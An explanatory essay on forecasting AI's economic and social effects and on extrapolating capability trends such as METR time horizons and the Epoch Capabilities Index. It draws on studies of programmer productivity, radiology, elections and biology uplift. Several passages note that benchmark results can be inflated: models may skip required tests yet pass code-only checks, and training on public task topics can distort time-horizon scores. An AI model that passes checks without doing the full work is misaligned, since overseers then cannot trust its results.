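- **Name a substitute.** For the office benchmark, the rule might say that if the tester corrects more than 5% of the tasks, it will rerun the leading model on the old set, and that if it stops publishing, three named experts will give the best available system 50 of the original tasks. If they can't do so within 60 days of the deadline, the question is void.

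## From what AI can do to what it changes

An AI system that can do a job changes little until a company turns it into a usable product, people buy it and employers rearrange work around it. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, productivity or elections therefore depend on several estimates besides capability, and each can be wrong. Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue by a wide margin, and have overestimated public concern, programmers' productivity and the decline of radiology. Many of these errors were in forecasts made a year or less ahead, so the difficulty of long-range forecasting can't explain them all.

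### A chain of estimates

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much clerical work AI will save by the end of 2028, and makes the following invented estimates.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of clerks' work that the best AI system can do | 60% |
| Part of that work for which firms can buy a reliable, affordable product | 50% |
| Share of clerks whose employers use the product | 40% |
| Time saved on that work, after checking and correcting | 50% |

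Multiplying the four estimates gives a saving of 6% of clerks' working time. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the saving will typically lie between about 3% and 14%. But the errors are probably related, because a more reliable system would do more of the work, sell to more firms and need less checking. If all four estimates are wrong in the same direction, the saving could be as low as 1% or as high as 30%.

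The last step, from time saved to a measured effect, could even reverse the expected result. An employer that saves 6% of its clerks' time might cut 6% of the jobs, clear a backlog, or take on more customers and hire.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a chain like this in 2024 to estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automating them would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Firms would save about 30% of labour costs on these tasks, and since labour is about half of total cost, the tasks would become 15% cheaper. The resulting gain is roughly 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

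Erdil objects that the 20% describes what language models could do at the time, and AI systems will probably learn many more tasks over ten years. The 23% is also shaky, because it comes from a study of computer vision. Doubling both figures would raise the gain to about 3%. Erdil's criticism matters less at two years than at ten, since firms will spend much of the next two years adopting abilities that already exist.

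### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

Besides benchmark scores, the AI Digest survey asked about several effects of AI. The median forecasts below come from Epoch AI.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion (out of date) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
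| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for model autonomy to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |

Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The forecast was 3.4 times that figure. The same growth from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (the latest month's rate extended over a year) with total revenue for 2025, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total.

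Respondents expected the share of people naming AI as the country's most important problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. A forecast of no change would have been far more accurate. Greater worry about AI would not necessarily raise this share, because people could be worried and still name the cost of living or immigration. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number. Those who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public within the year.

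The three forecasts about risk ratings have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the forecast about biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's "high" rating required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training in making a known one. Many respondents argued convincingly that the first condition was unlikely to be met but didn't take the second seriously enough. The ratings are also OpenAI's own judgements of its models, so respondents had to predict how cautious the company would be as well as what its models could do.

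Some forecasts on these questions were too high and others too low, and the older Metaculus tournament also showed no clear bias. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high on average, but Prieto found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI tools helped experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

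| Who estimated AI's effect | Estimated change in time per task | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less | 58 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 57 |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less | 43 |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 39 |
| Nobody (no-change baseline) | No change | 19 |
| Measured result | 19% more | – |

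The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI helped. Even after finishing, they still believed it had made them faster. All the groups were estimating the effect of existing tools, so none had to foresee a new model or a change in the market.

The experts had some basis for their optimism. In one earlier experiment, programmers using AI had written a very simple web server in 56% less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found a cut of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, when 96 Google engineers did a more realistic task. The experts' forecasts lie about midway between these results. But METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, and those projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of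 the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

Becker and colleagues also found early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution while leaving out tests and documentation that the projects required. Such a system would do well on a benchmark that checks only whether the code works, but a developer would still have to add the missing tests and documentation.

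The result does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, and the setting was unusually hard for AI. The result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

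METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, and the developer withholds those three, the trial will find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers.

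Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive chart that adds little to a project. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

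Forecasters therefore have no reliable figure for AI's effect on programming today from which to predict its effect in 2028. The survey's threefold gain in speed is much too high a starting point if taken as a gain in output, and the result of the early 2025 trial is too low.

### Radiologists after Hinton's warning

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story quotes him adding that it might take ten. He was forecasting much further ahead than three years, but the example is useful because both deadlines have now passed or nearly passed.

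Instead, the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and 7,469 positions were open in May 2026. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton later admitted that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and had overestimated the speed of change, according to The Decoder.

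Hinton's forecast about capability came partly true. Mousa notes that in 2017 a model called CheXNet already detected pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists. Companies also turned such models into products, and 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with US approval are for radiology (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The forecast failed mostly at the later steps.

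- **Reliability in new places.** According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's talk, adds that a model needs millions of well-labelled images, which don't exist for many conditions, and that someone has to know which model to use.
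- **Rules and liability.** The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI system working alone missed a tumour.
- **Other work.** Radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, teach, and in some cases carry out procedures.
- **Rising demand.** Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI has made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

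The last two reasons would have protected most jobs even if the technology had worked much better. If AI had halved the time radiologists spent interpreting images, it would have saved 18% of their working time. But with 25% more cases, and other work growing in proportion, hospitals would still have needed slightly more radiologists than before.

AI saves some radiologists time. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop a tool for kidney images saves 15 to 30 minutes per image. But fewer than half of radiologists use AI, and Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) finds that the tools need so much checking that they have not yet relieved heavy workloads. An interviewee compares them to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than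 ordinary cars.

Radiology, often cited as evidence that AI will not take people's jobs, is a single and rather favourable case. Few other occupations legally require a licensed person to do the final work or had a shortage of staff to begin with. Translators and call-centre workers have much less protection. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs, but this is also a forecast, and AI may change a great deal over that period.

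### The dispute about young workers

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from people at the start of their careers. In 2025, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, they reported that these young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers, but that there was no widespread displacement of workers.

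Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would hurt young programmers badly. The economists reply that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies, so these explanations probably do not fully explain it. Still, employers did not assign AI to occupations at random, and exposed jobs may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

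Studies of the whole workforce have found much less. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 1% of all workers, a 19% fall in their number lowers total employment by less than 0.2%, too little to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

A forecast that AI will hurt young programmers could thus be right even if a forecast that it will raise national unemployment is wrong. Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years goes far beyond either finding. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei has since argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

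### Biological knowledge and laboratory skill

Forecasters have also underestimated what AI systems know about biology. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the study came out. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest respondents made the same mistake when they underestimated OpenAI's biological risk rating.

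A laboratory trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, seems to point the other way. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed the core series of tasks, and 5.2% of those with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

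Both results can be true, because the test measured whether a model could answer questions and the trial measured whether beginners could do physical work with its help. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a beginner may contaminate them anyway, or fail to notice the detail the model needs to identify the problem. Beginners may also ask poor questions and fail to recognise a wrong answer.

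The trial is also weak evidence that AI gives no help. Its percentages correspond to about four successes with AI and five without. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this small would probably not have detected it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models also dated from mid-2025, so we can infer little from the result about what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

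Whether laboratory skill leads to actual harm is even harder to check. The median expert in the institute's study put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Even at the higher rate, there is a 97% chance of no such epidemic in any two-year period. A 2027 without one would therefore be weak evidence for either estimate over the other, although one is five times the other.

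### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It linked the danger to AI and to the many elections due in that period. This is one of the few prominent warnings about AI's effects that looked about two years ahead, although it came with no criteria for judging whether a risk had turned out to be the "most severe".

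Researchers found much less AI disinformation in the 2024 elections than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed the results. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections that year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. In many of the other cases, they argued, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

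The people who warned about fakes were mostly right about capability, since by 2024 anyone could make a convincing fake voice or picture. But they wrongly assumed that a shortage of convincing fakes had been holding propagandists back. Propagandists can put a misleading caption on a real photograph for free, and people who share false stories often already want to believe them.

These studies have gaps. Counting viral posts misses private messages and fake recordings that circulate only in one town, and nobody can rerun an election without AI to see whether the result changes. Meta also had a commercial interest in reporting a low figure. The evidence is strong enough to reject the prediction of an obvious wave of AI deception in 2024, but not to rule out a small effect in a close contest.

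### Slow or fast diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a general reason to expect delays of this kind. They think AI may eventually transform society as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, people starting to use those products, and the longer process of organisations changing to use them well. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to shorten the later stages, because companies must still learn where a system fails, regulators must approve it in fields such as medicine, and workers must learn new skills.

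Sarma and colleagues' main precedent is the electrification of factories. They cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

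Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that counting users overstates how far AI has spread. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it only occasionally, and it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than machinery. A company can deliver a new model to every customer the same day, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. The two sides probably disagree most about this. Factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, but an AI system that can use a firm's existing software, read its old emails and ask colleagues for help might fit in much as a new employee does. If it can't, managers will have to reorganise the work first, which will take years.

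The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses supports the slow view. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the survey question unchanged, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, the share would reach 34% after two more years if growth is linear, or 37% if it follows a logistic curve. On the logistic curve, reaching 90% would take about nine years. That is shorter than the factories' wait for productivity gains, but far slower than the growth in AI's benchmark scores.

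Epoch AI thinks the survey broadly supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. It treats revenue as the possible exception. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fifteenfold between the end of 2024 and July 2026, which supports the optimists' view.

The two measures can differ so much because the Census question counts a firm once, whether it has one subscription or thousands of AI agents. Suppose the number of customers grows by 35% a year, roughly the rate in the Census figures, while revenue grows eightfold, as the frontier companies' combined revenue has been doing in 2026. Spending per customer must then grow about sixfold. This calculation is rough, since the companies also sell to consumers and to customers abroad, but it suggests that a minority of heavy users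 account for much of the growth.

Neither revenue nor adoption shows how much useful work AI does. A firm can pay for AI without gaining from it, and some of the revenue comes from start-ups spending investors' money. Still, it is hard to reconcile high revenue with the view that AI is barely used, or slow adoption with the view that it will reorganise most workplaces by 2028.

For forecasts 18 to 36 months ahead, the slow view has been more accurate about employment in whole professions, and the fast view about spending and, more recently, the use of AI in programming. A forecaster can often tell which view applies by asking what has to change before the effect can occur. A software company can start using a better model immediately, but a hospital that wants AI to read scans without a radiologist has to wait for the payment rules to change.

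## Extending measured trends

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off its value at a future date. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, which makes it easier to check than an expert's judgement. Extrapolation has been far more accurate than assuming no change, but the forecast depends heavily on which years of data are used. Progress sped up in 2024, and forecasts from lines fitted to long records have since been much too low.

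### The choices behind a trend line

A forecaster who extends a trend has to make four choices.

1. **The measure.** It needs a history of several years and room to rise until the forecast falls due.
2. **The transformation.** A quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line only after the forecaster takes its logarithm. Benchmark percentages need the logit instead.
3. **The data window.** This is the period whose measurements go into the fit.
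4. **The error model.** It turns a single line into a range, and has to cover errors in the measurements, in the slope and in the assumption that the slope will last.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind, and shows how much each choice matters.

### From human working times to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. A typical one-hour task is writing a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is making a financial simulation run many times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one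 hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each model. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is the model's time horizon at 50% success. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.86 would complete 97% of one-minute tasks, 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon at 80% success would be 12 minutes.

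The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. According to the fitted line, the time horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's time horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's time horizon but leave the slope almost unchanged. The slope also affects long forecasts more than the starting time horizon does. They calculate that a model with o1's time horizon of 39 minutes needs about eight doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, which takes 4.8 years at the historical rate. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were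 twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for two hours or do everything a person does in that time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the paper's main authors complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

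Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

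Leading models crossed that easy stretch mostly in 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up that year may come from the scale. The scale can't explain the growth that followed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, which means the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

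### What the data window does to the forecast

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table shows how much a time horizon would grow at each rate.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months |
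|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 6-fold | 11-fold | 39-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold | 48-fold | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 71-fold | About 300-fold | About 5,000-fold |

METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At the slowest rate, that would grow to about 140 hours by February 2028, or three and a half working weeks. The middle rate would give 570 hours, more than three working months, and the fastest would give 3,500 hours, almost two working years.

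These differences look smaller when expressed in time. If progress doubles every 89 days and a forecaster assumes 207, the forecast after two years is about 25 times too low, but it matches the level reached only about 14 months earlier. In general, if progress is $r$ times as fast as the forecaster assumes, the forecast lags by $T(1 - 1/r)$ after a period $T$. If progress is twice as fast as expected, a two-year forecast lags by a year.

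Short windows reflect recent conditions but contain few models. In their first published estimate, Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the faster trend because only seven frontier models had come out in 2024 and early 2025. If measurements come at regular intervals, halving the window makes the slope almost three times as uncertain, because it leaves half as many points over half the span.

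The choice of tasks changes the slope too. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, which implies 21-fold growth in two years, compared with 48-fold on the new tasks. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are probably a slightly different kind of task. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

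### Why the statistical range is too narrow

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over two years, that uncertainty can make the forecast too high or too low by a factor of about 2.2. The starting value is often also uncertain by a factor of two. If these errors are independent, the combined factor is about 2.9, and the forecast of 570 hours for February 2028 becomes a range of roughly 200 to 1,600 hours.

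That range contains neither the 140 hours from the longest window nor the 3,500 hours from the shortest. It includes the uncertainty from chance in the choice of tasks, but not the uncertainty from the fact that the window could be wrong or the slope could change.

Other error models also leave out sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend after resampling the models 10,000 times. Its ranges therefore cover variation between models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks and attempts as well as models, and estimated that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month in about mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They warned that the range left out future changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work, and that these two factors accounted for most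 of their uncertainty.

The predicted range already looks too late. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours doubles only every 207 days, it would reach one working month by April 2028, just before the range begins. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would get there by January 2027.

### Testing the trend on the past

A back-test applies a method to an earlier date and compares its forecast with what happened. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. Doubling that every 207 days gives 2 hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, six times the forecast. The forecast trend would have reached 12 hours almost a year and a half later.

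The test is too easy, because the slope of 207 days comes from models released up to 2025. A strict test must use only what a forecaster could have known at the time. The next table includes lines drawn through just two earlier models and extended to February 2026.

| Forecast made from | Models that set the slope | Doubling time | Lead time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | All from 2019 to early 2025 (hindsight) | 207 days | 35 months | 2.0 hours |
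| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-2 and GPT-4 | 222 days | 35 months | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-4's November 2023 version | GPT-2 and that version | 256 days | 27 months | 0.6 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days | 11 months | 4.0 hours |

All four forecasts are too low. The November 2023 forecast is the worst because METR measured a time horizon of only 3.6 minutes for that month's version of GPT-4, so the best time horizon had hardly changed in eight months. A regression through more models would depend less on the last data point. But there were few other models to add in 2023, and Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a score of zero on the longer tasks without running it, because it couldn't handle the software around those tasks.

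Even these tests use some hindsight. Nobody could have extended a time-horizon trend in 2023, because METR first published the measure in March 2025. METR had added 66 very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, which would all have scored close to zero on the other tasks. Its first attempt at a trend had only two models from 2023, and the resulting error bars were very wide.

The forecast also depends on whether the line is fitted to the logarithms of the data. Without logarithms, a straight line through the last row's two models would have given under one and a half hours for February 2026. METR chose exponential growth because it fits the record much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve because the record shows no slowing and tiny changes in the data would enormously change the eventual ceiling.

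METR has also revised the values themselves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's software had mistakenly penalised steep curves, making all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the newest models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure, while GPT-4's 3.5 minutes comes from the January table. GPT-4's value on the old tasks was 5.4 minutes, which would have raised the 35-month forecast from 2 hours to about 3. None of these revisions closes the gap between the forecast and the measured 12 hours.

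A forecaster in March 2025 could have made a better prediction by relying on the newest data. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR noted then that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though that estimate rested on six models. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes, those rates give 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, and the actual result fell within that range.

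### When the tasks run out

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires many tasks around that length and some that are clearly harder. By 2026 it no longer had enough such tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

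Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to spend days or weeks on each one, some fail or give up, and a computer often can't grade the result. But a shortage of tasks at any length makes the measurement easy to distort. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the leading models passed through in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that improved its models on those topics, even by accident, could have lengthened their time horizons considerably.

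METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon depends heavily on a few tasks. The estimate falls from 12 hours to just over 7 without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did extremely well on the five research problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects the small number of problems.

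A model can get a lower time horizon for a better performance because of the shape of the logistic curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the unaltered data, the model occasionally fails at trivial tasks. The curve can allow for these failures only by sloping gently, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

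Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also make the longest time horizons too high. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. It is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest estimates, just as the students with the top marks in an exam were probably a little lucky. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. By the summer, the three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270.

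### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks, without using human working times. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the candidates and whole benchmarks are the questions.

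In an invented example, model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. On the logit scale these scores are 1 and −2, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, a logit of 1, so its logit on the easy one should be about 4. Model C was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 50%, a logit of 0. Model B is therefore four units ahead of model C, although they were tested on different benchmarks. The real index applies this method to many models and benchmarks at once, and converts the result to a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

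The index can keep rising after models reach the top score on any one benchmark, because a harder benchmark can replace it, provided that some models have been tested on both. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index's units are harder to interpret. Someone can picture a task that takes a programmer 12 hours, but an index score of 167 doesn't correspond to anything so concrete.

Epoch AI puts the recent pace at about 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the period. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At 14 to 16 points a year, the best score in September 2028 would be between 195 and 199. If progress slowed to its pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year, the score would be 183.

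In a back-test on this index, extending the trend worked well when the slope held. The best score rose from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or 17 points a year. Extending that line for ten months gives 168 for September 2026, one point above the actual score. But the test is short, and its April 2024 starting point relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI only later found that the pace changed then. The same method, applied in April 2024 with the older pace, misses the score 19 months later by 14 points.

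### Published extrapolations that have come due

In a back-test, the forecaster already knows the outcome and can unconsciously choose a method that fits it. A forecast published beforehand is better evidence. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues extended trends on three benchmarks to January 2026, 11 months ahead (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*).

Researchers first fitted a line to the Elo ratings of leading models against their release dates. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its benchmark score. Using the ratings let them include many models that nobody had run on the benchmark.

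Before forecasting future models, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" tested six methods on 38 models, each time fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. For the leading models, predicting Elo ratings first and then benchmark scores from those ratings gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to scores and release dates. Using a combined score from several benchmarks instead of Elo reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but fewer of the newest models had the necessary scores. With either intermediate measure, release dates predicted scores better than training compute did.

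They made one set of forecasts for models in a simple harness and another for models in the best harness available. Epoch AI reports the best scores at the end of 2025, which are more comparable to the second set. The last column shows the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey, whose respondents answered at about the same time.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast, simple harness | Trend forecast, best harness | Best score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median |
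|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None given | 1.13 | 1.1 |

With the best harness, the trend was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 too low on Cybench. The survey's errors were in the same directions and slightly larger. On RE-Bench, people's forecasts were much more accurate than the trend. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their figure for that benchmark might be too low, because it was based on tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models. They had also warned that progress might be faster than their curves implied, because most of their data predated reasoning models.

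All three trend forecasts were still better than assuming no change. A forecast that repeated the late-2024 scores would have missed by about 19 points on SWE-bench Verified, by at least 37 on Cybench and by 0.5 on RE-Bench.

The paper also predicted when models would score 1 on RE-Bench, the level of human experts. Its best guess was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score by the end of 2025, a year before the best guess but within the range. However, a range of almost eight years is too wide to help much with planning for 2027.

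In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that METR's long-run trend, extended from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her own forecasts, she thought the software ones already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February, but METR can no longer reliably tell from its tasks when a model passes 20 hours.

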